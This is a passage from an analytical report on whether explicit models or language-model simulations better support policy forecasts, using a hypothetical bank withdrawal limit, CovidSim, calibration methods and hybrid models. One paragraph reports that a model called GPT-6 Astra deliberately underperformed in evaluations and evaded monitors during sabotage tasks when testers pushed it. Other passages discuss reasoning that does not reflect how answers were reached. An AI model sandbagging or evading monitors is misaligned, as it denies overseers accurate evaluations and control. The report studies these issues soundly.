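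Neither argument establishes its claim. In the explicit version, the economists consider values of k up to 1.2 plausible, which would raise the forecast to 31 percent. The reviewer can therefore use the argument's own figures to reject it, or ask for better evidence that k is below 0.9. In the other version, the whole range lies below 25 percent, but one result in five should fall outside it. If half of those results are above the range, there is a 10 percent chance that more than 24 percent of depositors will try to withdraw. A regulator might accept that risk for an email but not for a measure that could cause a bank to fail.

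The staff could convert the language model's forecast into a value of k, about 0.27, and compare it with the economists' estimate. That number would summarise the model's answer, but it wouldn't show that the model applies any such rule or how its forecast would change if the bank's losses grew.

The language model's argument has one clear advantage, which is that 200 of the model's forecasts have been compared with outcomes. The explicit rule has no such record, and an untested assumption isn't better evidence just because it is written down where people can read it. But the forecasts were for ordinary experiments, so their value here depends on whether the model's accuracy in those experiments is a good guide to its accuracy in a panic.

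Accountability for errors matters before anything goes wrong, because a person who will have to defend a number has a reason to check it. Some researchers argue that nobody should simulate a whole society with language models unless someone is accountable for the results. They also want the people being simulated to take part, and they warn against treating simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical outputs. For example, depositors who live from one wage payment to the next might point out that a low daily withdrawal limit would stop them paying rent. Rent is missing from both arguments above, which are based only on how many people try to withdraw.

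### The case for an explicit model

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued that explaining an opaque model after the fact is a poor substitute for using a model that people can understand. A separate explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because then it would be the same model. If it matches the original's predictions 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 percent of cases, and the user may not know which ones.

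Rudin also disputed the common belief that clarity requires giving up accuracy. Her main example was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A short list of rules performed about as well on data from Florida. It predicted an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check the facts behind such a prediction and challenge an error, which is much harder with a secret formula. She suggested that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well.

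Rudin's argument is strongest for tabular data with meaningful columns, where thousands of similar cases allow a fair comparison. The lottery experiments of Andrews and his co-authors fit it well, since prospect theory was nearly as accurate as a random forest within the same group of people. For a withdrawal limit, nobody knows whether an equally accurate interpretable model exists, so it is unclear what her rule requires of the regulator.

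*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and their co-authors, makes a different argument for explicit structure. It aims for quantitative safety guarantees, which require a world model that describes how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. The proof shows that the system meets the specification in the situations that the world model allows. Reviewers therefore have to be able to examine the world model, because if it omits a possible reaction, the system can be dangerous even when the proof is valid. This kind of guarantee needs an explicit model, but the argument does not show whether such a model of depositors can be accurate enough.

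Bank supervisors have long looked beyond a model's track record. American supervisors have published guidance on banks' models since 2011, and replaced it in April 2026. The current version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, recommends that validators assess a model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, including its assumptions, qualitative judgements and choice of data. It also recommends that they compare the model's outputs with real outcomes and monitor it as conditions change, and that objective experts with enough standing to force changes challenge it throughout.

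The guidance only partly supports explicit structure. The agencies say that evaluating a model's theory may be important for some models, while measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models "may be more practical" for others. A bank could therefore defend a model as sound even if it has no theory of behaviour. The agencies also say that a model's inherent risk grows with its complexity and the number of its assumptions, which counts against an elaborate simulation as much as against a neural network.

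The guidance wouldn't settle the regulator's choice either. It concerns banks' own models, mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that ignoring it won't in itself bring supervisory criticism. It excludes generative AI, which includes language models, as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to decide how to govern such systems. It does cover other models bought from outside suppliers. The agencies expect a bank to understand such a model's design and check its performance, even if the supplier withholds the code, data or method. A regulator that rents a language model from its developer has the same difficulty.

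### An audit of CovidSim

CovidSim, an epidemic simulation developed at Imperial College London, shows what an outside audit of an explicit model can find. The British government relied on it, among other evidence, when deciding in March 2020 how to respond to COVID-19. The simulation represents people in households, schools and workplaces, and users can switch on measures such as school closures and social distancing.

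In *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, Wouter Edeling and colleagues (2021) examined how much CovidSim's forecasts depended on its inputs. They varied the inputs together because a change in one can alter the effect of another. They found that the results were most sensitive to 19 of the model's 940 parameters. The relative uncertainty in the outputs was up to three times as large as in these inputs. If the inputs were typically uncertain by 10 percent, forecast deaths could be uncertain by about 30 percent.

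Three of the 19 inputs accounted for much of the variation. One was biological: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The other two were how much social distancing reduced contacts and how long people with symptoms took to begin isolating. Both depend on how people and institutions respond, and in March 2020 Britain had almost no data on either. The simulation needed a model of social response to set these two inputs, and its users supplied one when they chose the values.

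The audit supports the case for explicit models in one respect. Edeling and his colleagues could name the inputs that mattered, so other researchers knew what to measure. A language model has no comparable list of inputs with separate meanings. Its weights are far more numerous and can't be interpreted one at a time, so auditors must rely mainly on other methods, such as varying its prompts.

But the audit also showed that readable code had provided little protection. A reader would have had trouble guessing which 19 of the 940 parameters deserved attention, and the published forecasts didn't show how far the uncertainty would grow. Outsiders couldn't have checked in time anyway, because the team released the code only after its results had influenced policy. A model that is explicit to its authors adds little to a safety case if reviewers can't run it before the decision.

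Edeling and his colleagues also found that the simulated results differed substantially from what happened, even after they allowed for uncertainty in the parameters. They concluded that analysts must also examine the model's structure and the scenarios it assumes. Varying the parameters can't reveal a cause that the model leaves out, because no parameter represents it.

The invented argument for the withdrawal limit has a fault of this kind. Its rule includes the effect of the announcement but not the effect of seeing other people withdraw. Suppose depositors decide in several rounds on Monday, and before each round after the first they learn what share tried to withdraw in the previous one. If each 10 percentage points of that share adds 0.2 to z, attempts rise from 18 percent to 24 percent in the second round and 27 percent in the third, and level off at about 28 percent. The claim fails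 even though k is exactly 0.5, as the economists estimated, and a reviewer who checked every number in the argument would have found no error.

Clarity can make such faults harder to see. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Some saw a clear model with few inputs and all its weights displayed, while others saw only its predictions. Those with the clear model were better at anticipating its predictions but worse at correcting it when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had overloaded them. The participants weren't professional auditors. Auditors may do better, particularly if someone is assigned to look for what the model leaves out, like whoever writes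 the dissenting report that OpenAI's guidelines require.

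## Can the implicit knowledge of a general-purpose model be audited well enough?

Serious errors can go unnoticed even in readable equations, as they did in CovidSim, so a reviewer may do better to check a model's predictions against outcomes than to examine its mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see that it worked. Regulators could likewise judge language models by their predictions, if someone can test them thoroughly enough.

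### Testing predictions against outcomes

Suppose that a forecast fails if it is wrong enough to cause a harmful decision, and that this happens with probability p. The chance that n independent tests produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

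A bound of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. A single failure raises that figure to about 4,700.

The tests must also be independent and represent the cases in which people will use the model. Vivalt scored GPT-6 Astra on 862 forecasting questions from only 21 papers. If every forecast had been good enough and the questions were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.35 percent. But if questions from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together, the record would be closer to 21 tests, and the bound would be about 13 percent.

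Rare interventions can't supply enough tests. If one country a year limited bank withdrawals, collecting 3,000 cases would take 3,000 years. Past limits are poor tests because their outcomes are probably in the model's training data. A developer could test thousands of small, common interventions, but the bound would apply only to those. The lottery experiments showed how large a model's errors can become when it is applied to unfamiliar cases.

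A narrower claim is easier to test. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that Manning and Horton used. A researcher defines a finite set of scenarios, for example by varying the number of players and the money at stake in an economic game, then tests the model on a random sample of them. This makes the test representative of the whole set, even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios. A regulator could do this with a thousand versions of a reassuring email, but not with national panics, because it has to observe how people respond in each sampled case.

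### Correcting predictions with human data

Hullman and colleagues contrast two ways of using human data to justify simulated answers. In heuristic validation, a researcher shows that simulated and human answers agree in one setting, then relies on simulated answers alone in a related one. The agreement may concern the direction of effects, their size, or whether judges can tell the answers apart. Li and Ji found that realistic answers are weak evidence of accurate effects. A model can also reproduce known effects and still tend to produce effects where humans show none. When Cui and colleagues replicated psychology experiments with language models, the models produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where the human results were not significant.

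Hullman and colleagues, building on work by Ludwig and colleagues, set out two conditions for replacing human answers entirely with a model's. The model must not have been trained on the scenarios that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, and its errors must not distort the quantity being estimated. Errors that differ between groups, such as insured and uninsured depositors, distort a comparison of those groups even if the model's overall accuracy is high. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90 percent accurate biased an estimate by roughly 30 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

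The alternative, statistical calibration, doesn't assume that the model is accurate. The researcher surveys some people, has the model predict the same people's answers, and uses the comparison to correct a much larger set of predictions. One estimator of an average is

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y-\lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{surveyed}}-\bar f_{\text{others}})$$

Here Ȳ is the average human answer, the two f̄ terms are the average predictions for the people surveyed and for many others like them, and λ is the weight given to the predictions. Suppose 20 percent of 400 surveyed depositors say they would withdraw. The model predicts 26 percent for those 400 and 24 percent for 100,000 others. If λ is 1, the estimate is 20 − (26 − 24) = 18 percent.

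If the 400 are a random sample, the two average predictions differ only by chance, so the correction is zero on average, however bad the model is. The correction helps because a sample with unusually nervous depositors also tends to have unusually high predictions, and the formula subtracts some of the excess.

In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) apply this idea to randomised experiments in which researchers observe outcomes for only some participants but have predictions for all of them. In the simplest version, the researcher corrects the averages for the treated and untreated groups and takes the difference. Some of their estimators use a separate weight for each group. They show that, under stated conditions on the design, their estimators are unbiased for the average treatment effect even in small samples. Their software,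 *mixedsubjects* (2026), offers seven estimators and helps researchers divide a budget between human answers and predictions.

The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts individuals. With a very large number of predictions, n human answers become as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) human answers alone, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual answers. A correlation of 0.35 increases the effective sample by 14 percent, and a correlation of 0.71 doubles it. Gains in practice have been modest. Hullman and colleagues report that combining 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. Another team gained up to 14 percent on two large social surveys.

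Both approaches need fresh human data from the setting in question. In heuristic validation, a model's agreement with human data from other settings doesn't reveal its errors in this one. In calibration, the people surveyed must represent the people in the forecast. A correction measured in a calm month will be wrong during a panic if the model's errors change. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* makes the same point about randomised experiments. Once predictions replace real responses, the experiment identifies the effect only by assumption.

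The regulator could survey depositors on Saturday, but asking how they would react to a withdrawal limit would reveal that it was considering one, which might start the run. Hullman and colleagues raise a question that applies even when a survey is harmless, which is whether a researcher with enough human data to measure the model's bias would be just as happy using that data alone.

### Asking the model for its reasons

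Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. An auditor could check faithful reasoning much as they would check an explicit argument.

One common test of faithfulness puts a hint, such as a suggested answer, in the prompt and checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the model relies on it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained to reason mentioned the hint less than 20 percent of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes evidence that reasoning can also be "performative", where the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

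The same review notes that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A model that has to combine a bank's cash, deposits and daily outflow probably depends on its written arithmetic. It may not need written steps to guess how frightened depositors will be, so its explanation of that guess deserves less trust. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models in one test. It also describes models that appear faithful but are hard to monitor because their reasoning leaves out key factors.

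Newer models aren't necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when GPT-6 Astra launched in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in unrelated text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, the company concludes that auditors need techniques beyond examining the chain of thought.

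These tests were for concealed misbehaviour, so they don't measure whether Astra's explanations of ordinary forecasts are faithful. But Astra, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, also made the most accurate forecasts in Vivalt's comparison. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same internal layers repeatedly, and that several safety experts fear other companies will extend the technique until a model's reasoning is completely opaque.

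An auditor can test a model's stated reason for a forecast. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes tests that change the factor cited as decisive and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Suppose a model forecasts heavy withdrawals and explains that depositors will take the limit as a sign of trouble at their bank. The regulator's staff could change the prompt so that a new law imposes the same limit on every bank, healthy or not. If the forecast withdrawals barely change, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one. If they fall, the reason has passed one test, though the model may still be wrong about depositors.

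### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a simple statistical model that predicts something of interest from these activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that separates the activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

Researchers have used both tools to study how language models represent emotions. Hullman and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model to simulate human behaviour, then using such tools to find which features of a message people may be reacting to. They regard this as a source of ideas for experiments with people and describe the field as being at an early stage. Nobody seems to have extracted from a language model anything comparable to k, which in the explicit withdrawal rule is the effect of announcing a limit.

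A successful probe can also give false reassurance. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for journeys between places in Manhattan. The models' predicted next turn was legal nearly 100 percent of the time, and a probe identified the current intersection in more than 90 percent of cases. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new journeys.

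The researchers then tested whether each model had a coherent map. If two routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, they can be continued in the same ways, so a model with a coherent map should treat them alike. On a test of this, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 out of 1. A model trained on random journeys scored 0.50, but a map reconstructed from its directions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

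An incoherent map could matter when a model has to handle detours. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid journeys fell from 99 to 69 percent, and with 10 percent replaced, it fell to 8 percent. The model trained on random journeys also had an incoherent map, but it still completed 97 percent of journeys with half its turns replaced. Broad training therefore made a model much more robust without giving it an accurate map of the streets.

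A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested a transformer trained to predict the positions of planets, which it did almost perfectly. After further training on examples of the gravitational force on each planet, the model made force predictions that implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity in each of five samples. It had learned to extend orbits without learning a law that it could also use to predict forces. A language model could likewise forecast ordinary withdrawals well and still have no consistent account of what a withdrawal limit changes.

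Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) show in *From Kepler to Newton* that this failure can be avoided. They changed how a transformer represents positions, so that nearby points are treated as similar, and added noise during training so that small errors don't accumulate. The transformer then learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent Newtonian forces. None of these changes built in the law of gravity, so a little general structure was enough. But Liu and colleagues knew which law to look for, and we have no agreed law of depositor behaviour to check a language model against.

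### Changing settings and changing models

Auditors can check, without knowing the true mechanism, whether a forecast about depositors depends much on technical choices that have nothing to do with them. It shouldn't. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, had nine models simulate 85 people who had answered questionnaires about whether the world is just and about their feelings towards Black and white Americans. The simulations used 252 combinations of model, randomness or reasoning setting, background information and question format.

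The two sets of human answers correlated at 0.26, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate combination gave 0.24, but raising the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18.

The human correlation is also uncertain, because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins repeatedly split them into two halves, the correlation in one half predicted the correlation in the other about as poorly as the simulations did. The spread across settings is still a problem for an audit, because a developer who tries enough combinations can find one that matches the human data by luck. Here, the best combination for one half of the people missed their correlation by only 0.003, but it missed the correlation in the other half by 0.38. In a similar exercise with 500 people from a national election survey, the chosen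 combination did almost as well on the second half as on the first. Auditors therefore need enough human data to choose the settings on one part and test them on another. Their results then apply to that combination of model, prompt and settings.

Developers often replace a model before enough outcomes accumulate to test it. If ten suitable outcomes arrived each week, 3,000 tests would take nearly six years. Auditors can't simply reuse the old tests on a new model, because its training data may include the results. A new model can also be better in one respect and worse in another, as Astra was better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. A regulator can avoid forced replacement by keeping its own copy of a model whose weights are public, but it then gives up later improvements.

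### Thousands of questions in a day

A language model is in some ways easier to examine than a human expert or a hand-built simulation. Suppose the regulator's staff list ten facts about the bank and the announcement, each with four plausible values. That gives about a million combinations, and the staff can run the model on a random sample of 3,000 in a day. If none of the forecasts puts withdrawals above 25 percent, the staff can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 in 1,000 of all the combinations would produce a forecast that high.

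The staff can easily reach the 3/n bound here because they can draw their own random sample of questions. But the result describes only the model's forecasts, which could all be wrong. It is most useful for finding risks to investigate. For example, the forecast might jump to 60 percent when the limit begins on payday. A hand-built simulation can also run thousands of times, but it can't respond to wage payments unless its builders included them.

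The staff can also ask a language model to list its forecast's assumptions, which might include that cash machines keep working and that no other bank announces a limit. The list may not describe how the model produced the forecast, but a reviewer can still check each assumption or change it in the prompt. Hullman and colleagues report that Binz and colleagues turned a language model's explanation of people's behaviour into a new cognitive model and measured how well that new model predicted people's choices. This tests whether the explanation is true of people, even if it describes the language model poorly.

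### Claims that an audit can support

Audits of predictions can support claims about frequent decisions with measured outcomes. If a regulator uses a language model to choose reassuring emails for the customers of many banks, 300 independent uses without a harmful error would support a claim that fewer than about 1 percent of uses cause one. The safety case must name the model, prompt and settings, and the claim would no longer apply if any of them changed or if the emails went out during a panic. Calibration with a properly sampled survey can also support a claim about an email's average effect on what customers say they would do.

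Repeated questioning can support claims about the model itself, for example that its forecast is stable when the staff reword the prompt, or that it seldom recommends a limit for a bank with enough cash. Stated reasons and probes are more useful for challenging a safety case than for supporting one. A stated reason that fails a test is evidence against the forecast, but passing the test doesn't establish that the model understands depositors.

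Neither these methods nor the explicit withdrawal rule can show that at most 25 percent of depositors will try to withdraw after the regulator announces an unprecedented limit. The regulator could instead make the safety case depend less on the forecast, for example by arranging emergency loans that would let the bank survive if 60 percent tried to withdraw. Its staff could then use the language model to search for circumstances in which more than 60 percent would try.

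## Does adding explicit structure to a general-purpose model still help?

If explicit structure were obsolete, adding it to a general-purpose model would not improve the model's forecasts. A full test needs forecasts of the same behaviour from the general-purpose model alone, the explicit model alone and a hybrid of the two. Many studies report only two of these three.

Hybrids also differ in where the structure goes. Researchers can put a theory in the prompt, use it to prepare the model's inputs or training data, or place learned behaviour inside an explicit simulation. They can also ask a language model to write the explicit model. As language models improve, some of these approaches may stop helping sooner than others.

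### Theory in the prompt

*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) compares all three kinds of forecast. It starts from a game that the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. In economists' terms, a level 0 player ignores the other player and asks for 20. A level 1 player expects the other to ask for 20 and so asks for 19, a level 2 player expects 19 and asks for 18, and so on.

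Of 108 students who played the game, 62 percent asked for 17 or 18. GPT-4o, given only the rules, asked for 19, the level-1 choice, in 87 percent of 1,000 attempts.

Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker", and had GPT-4o play the game 100 times with each. They then searched for the mixture of prompts that came closest to the students' choices:

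$$\min_{w}\; d\Big(P,\;\sum_\theta w_\theta \hat P_\theta\Big),\qquad \sum_\theta w_\theta=1,\quad w_\theta\ge 0$$

Here P is the distribution of the students' choices, P̂_θ is the distribution that prompt θ produces, w_θ is the prompt's weight and d is a measure of distance. The prompt quoted above received 47 percent of the weight, and one covering levels 0 to 5 received 34 percent. On two variants of the game with different payoffs, the same mixture was again much closer to the students' choices than GPT-4o alone was.

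Testing on the variants mattered because prompts not based on any theory could also fit the original game. Agents told to always pick a particular number fitted the original game perfectly but did worse than unprompted GPT-4o on both variants. A mixture of historical figures that was 89 percent Julius Caesar fitted even the original game poorly.

The main test used the same prompts and weights on a much larger set of games. The researchers defined 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rules for earning points. Some games reward players for matching each other, while others let only one player win the bonus. The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play them. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained, or about three people per game.

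For each game, the researchers compared the probabilities that two forecasts had given to what people actually chose:

$$\Lambda=\text{average over games of}\;\big[\log \hat P_{\text{hybrid}}(y)-\log \hat P_{\text{other}}(y)\big]$$

Here y is a player's choice, and e^Λ is the typical ratio between the two probabilities. Λ was 0.43 against unprompted GPT-4o, so the hybrid typically gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability. The ratio was 1.48 against the cognitive hierarchy model, an established explicit model in which players reason to different depths. It was 1.38 against a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's. Because the games were a random sample, these averages also apply to the full set of 883,320 games.

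The hybrid's advantage over uniform guessing, which gives every option the same probability, was much smaller, at 1.22. In a game with ten options, that is like giving the chosen option 12 percent instead of 10. Dividing 1.22 by the other ratios shows that GPT-4o and both theories did worse than uniform guessing on this measure:

| Forecast | Typical probability of people's choices, relative to uniform guessing | People who chose the forecast's top option | People who chose one of its top three |
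|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 1.22 | 24% | 53% |
| Unprompted GPT-4o | 0.79 | 17% | 39% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 0.82 | 29% | 50% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.88 | 30% | 50% |

Both theories were better than the hybrid at predicting the most popular choice. They lost to the hybrid because they gave too little probability to the other options that people chose. Every player chose an option with nonzero probability in the equilibrium in only 18 percent of games.

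To stop such misses from making a score infinitely bad, Manning and Horton assumed that a fifth of choices are random. They did not adjust the cognitive hierarchy model, which already includes random players. When they assumed 5 percent instead, the hybrid's ratio rose to 2.5 against the equilibrium but fell to 1.11 against uniform guessing. The hybrid forecast the whole spread of choices best, but its margin depends on this assumption.

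The comparison may have favoured the hybrid in other ways. Its weights came from a closely related game, while the cognitive hierarchy model used an average reasoning depth of 1.5 from earlier literature. A better value might have narrowed the gap. The researchers also added the comparison with this model after registering their plan. The hybrid's agents reasoned in writing before choosing, which may explain part of their lead over unprompted GPT-4o. But the historical figures apparently did the same and gained little from it, so the theory probably contributed too.

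The hybrid worked because the theory described how far ahead people think and how much they differ, while GPT-4o worked out what thinking two steps ahead would mean under unfamiliar rules. Manning and Horton could not apply the level-based theory to the new games without a language model, because they had no mechanical way to identify the level-0, or obvious, choice in each one. When the bonus is large, for instance, the obvious choice may not be the highest number.

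They also suggest that agents of this kind are less vulnerable to the Lucas critique, because a language model can interpret a new policy and adapt to it. Their games support a limited form of this claim. The agents responded to each game's new incentives without refitting. But the researchers assumed that the mixture of reasoning depths would stay the same from game to game, so it served as a set of structural parameters. The players also knew the rules and played only once, so they had no reason to form expectations about future policy.

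In another experiment, Manning and Horton predicted how people share money. They gave each agent scores from 1 to 10 for how much it cared about its own payoff, the total payoff and equality. On the six games used to set these scores, adding them cut the average gap between simulated and real choices by about half, from 42 to 20 percentage points. On eight new three-player games, it cut the gap by only about a fifth, from 26 to 21 points.

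A bank regulator could write prompts for depositors who look only at the bank's accounts, those who expect others to panic, and those who expect others to expect a panic. The regulator could use past bank runs to weight the prompts, but there are few of them, and they differ in much more than their payoffs. A theory could also improve the forecast but distort the explanation, as Li and Ji's environmental theory did when it made simulated people's actions follow their beliefs too closely.

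### Theory in the inputs and training data

A researcher can also use an explicit model to decide what information the language model receives. *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for pension enrolment among China's flexible workers, who have no employer to enrol them. These workers can stay out, join a cheap residents' scheme with low benefits, or join the employees' scheme and pay the full contribution themselves.

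The researchers first fitted probit regressions, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to survey data. The results showed which factors went with enrolment, such as income, assets and years of past contributions. They then turned some of these into cues for the prompt. One cue was the burden of joining a scheme:

$$R=\frac{\text{minimum yearly contribution}}{\max(\text{own income},\ \text{household income per person},\ \text{net household assets per person})}$$

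The researchers treated the residents' scheme as affordable if the burden was below 1 percent, and the employees' scheme as affordable if it was below 25 percent. Suppose the minimum contribution is 200 yuan, and a worker earns 5,000 yuan a year but has net household assets of 100,000 yuan per person. The burden is 0.2 percent, so the scheme is affordable despite the low income.

The cues helped one language model much more than another. On 2,350 workers set aside for testing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 468 errors without the cues and 246 with them. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false predictions of enrolment, rose by 0.062. The weaker Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B improved only slightly, and that gain could have been chance.

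One worker's case suggests that this happens because stating a relevant quantity doesn't help a model that can't weigh it against the rest of the case. The worker had a very low income but substantial household assets and 14 unbroken years of contributions. The residents' scheme would have cost 0.03 percent of the worker's resources. Qwen's prompt included this figure, but Qwen still predicted that the worker would stay out.

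Li and colleagues then trained Qwen on explanations that Claude had written with the help of the cues, after correcting those that led to wrong answers. Qwen's score rose from 0.787 to 0.932, slightly above Claude's 0.921. But a version without the corrected explanations scored 0.935, and the general-purpose Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.937. Neither score was clearly different from 0.932. On four other Chinese surveys, the specialised model averaged 0.755 and Opus averaged 0.772, which again was not a clear difference. A stronger general-purpose model could therefore match a weaker one trained specially for the task.

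These results don't isolate the value of theory. The cues also contained provincial pension rules, so part of Claude's improvement may have come from those facts. The study also predicted who had enrolled, not how enrolment would change if the government lowered the minimum contribution. Provinces with low contributions may differ in other ways that encourage people to join. Changing the contribution in the prompt could then give the wrong treatment effect, even if the model predicts current enrolment well.

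Structure can enter even earlier, through simulated training data, as when Xu trained networks on economies with varied policy rules. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* applies this approach to forecasting real data. It estimates a structural model of the American economy on 50 quarters, from 1947 to 1959, and uses it to simulate 10 million quarters. It then trains a transformer on batches that are 90 percent simulated and 10 percent real. The real data covers only 231 quarters, far too few to train a transformer in the usual way.

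The developers divided each of seven economic variables, including inflation and output growth, into ten bands and had the transformer predict each variable's band for the next quarter. Over 31 quarters from late 2017 to mid-2025, the transformer chose the right band for every variable at least as often as a vector autoregression, a standard regression of several series on their own past values. The transformer's overall performance worsened when the developers reduced the influence of the simulated data.

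Theory estimated before 1960 still improved forecasts during the pandemic. But the transformer has only about 50,000 parameters and no broad training, so it isn't a general-purpose model. The experiment shows that theory can make up for scarce data, but not whether a large language model's training on text about many economies already does so.

### Learned behaviour inside an explicit model

In other hybrids, the explicit model is a simulation and a learned model supplies the behaviour of the people in it. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for COVID-19 in France.

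Language models simulated which contacts people would keep during the pandemic, given diaries of their contacts from before it and each week's restrictions and infection levels. In the first lockdown, the average fell from 12.7 contacts a day to between 3.2 and 3.7, depending on the language model, compared with an estimate of 3.4 from mobility data. An epidemic model used the simulated contacts to calculate infections and hospital admissions, and the language models then used the new infection levels to simulate the next week's contacts.

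The researchers tested four-week forecasts of hospital admissions from 13 starting dates in autumn 2020. They scored each forecast on its accuracy and the width of its ranges, where lower is better. The hybrid averaged 1,298, the same epidemic model with contacts from mobility data scored 2,443, and three statistical methods scored between 3,047 and 4,148. The best statistical method was as good as the hybrid one week ahead, so the hybrid's advantage came in longer-range forecasts, when behaviour had more time to change.

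The mobility version held contacts constant for all four weeks because nobody knew future mobility. The result therefore shows that letting behaviour respond to the epidemic is better than assuming it won't. A stronger baseline would be a hand-written rule such as β = β₀/(1 + kD), which also reduces contacts as deaths rise. The language models had probably trained on accounts of the French epidemic, and restricting the prompt to what people knew in October 2020 doesn't remove those accounts from the weights.

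The forecasts were worst just before the second national lockdown. For the weeks beginning 12 and 26 October, the hybrid predicted 51 and 38 percent more contacts than in the later reconstruction, which used the actual restrictions. The forecasts held government policy fixed for four weeks. But the government was also reacting to the epidemic, so its decisions were part of the social response to be predicted.

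This study gives more direct support for adding a language model to an epidemic simulation than for giving a language model epidemic equations to work with. Showing that the equations help would require comparing the hybrid with language models that forecast admissions directly. The equations track how many people are infected or immune, which may be hard to do reliably in text, but a strong model could perhaps write a program to do it.

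The same arrangement can represent an entire economy. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated households to imitate decisions in household data, then uses a structural economic model to determine how those decisions affect the economy. The researchers considered learning the whole system from data but found it impractical, partly because few data sets record households, firms and markets reacting to the same event.

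The simulated distribution of household consumption overlapped the real one by 94.9 percent, but changes in working hours were harder to predict. The forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8 percent of actual output, consumption and productive capital. These quantities usually change by only a few percent a year, so this was a fairly easy test. Sudden changes, such as the one in 2020, were harder to predict.

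Mi and colleagues also had a language model choose tax policies. Under an epidemic shock, it achieved 10.29 percent higher GDP when it could first try candidate policies in the simulation than when it chose directly. But GDP was measured in that same simulation, so the language model could reject any candidate that did badly there before its final choice was scored. Even a simulation that misrepresented the economy could produce a large gain this way.

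The learned households have the problem Lucas described. They imitate decisions that real households made under past taxes, so they may respond to a permanent tax change as if it were temporary. The structural model around them can enforce budgets and track debt, but it can't correct a response learned under a different policy. The modeller has specified the parts that are easiest to write down and left the main question, how households respond to a policy change, to the learned part.

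### Explicit models that a language model writes

A language model can also produce the structure. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), Benjamin Manning, Kehang Zhu and John Horton described a system that proposes causes of an outcome, writes them as a causal model, and runs experiments on simulated people to estimate the strength of each cause. They applied it to bargaining, a bail hearing, a job interview and an auction.

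The language model predicted the auction's prices inaccurately when asked directly, but much more accurately when it could use the fitted causal model. The explicit structure helped, even though no person had written that particular causal model, because the experiments revealed regularities that the language model didn't apply when it answered directly.

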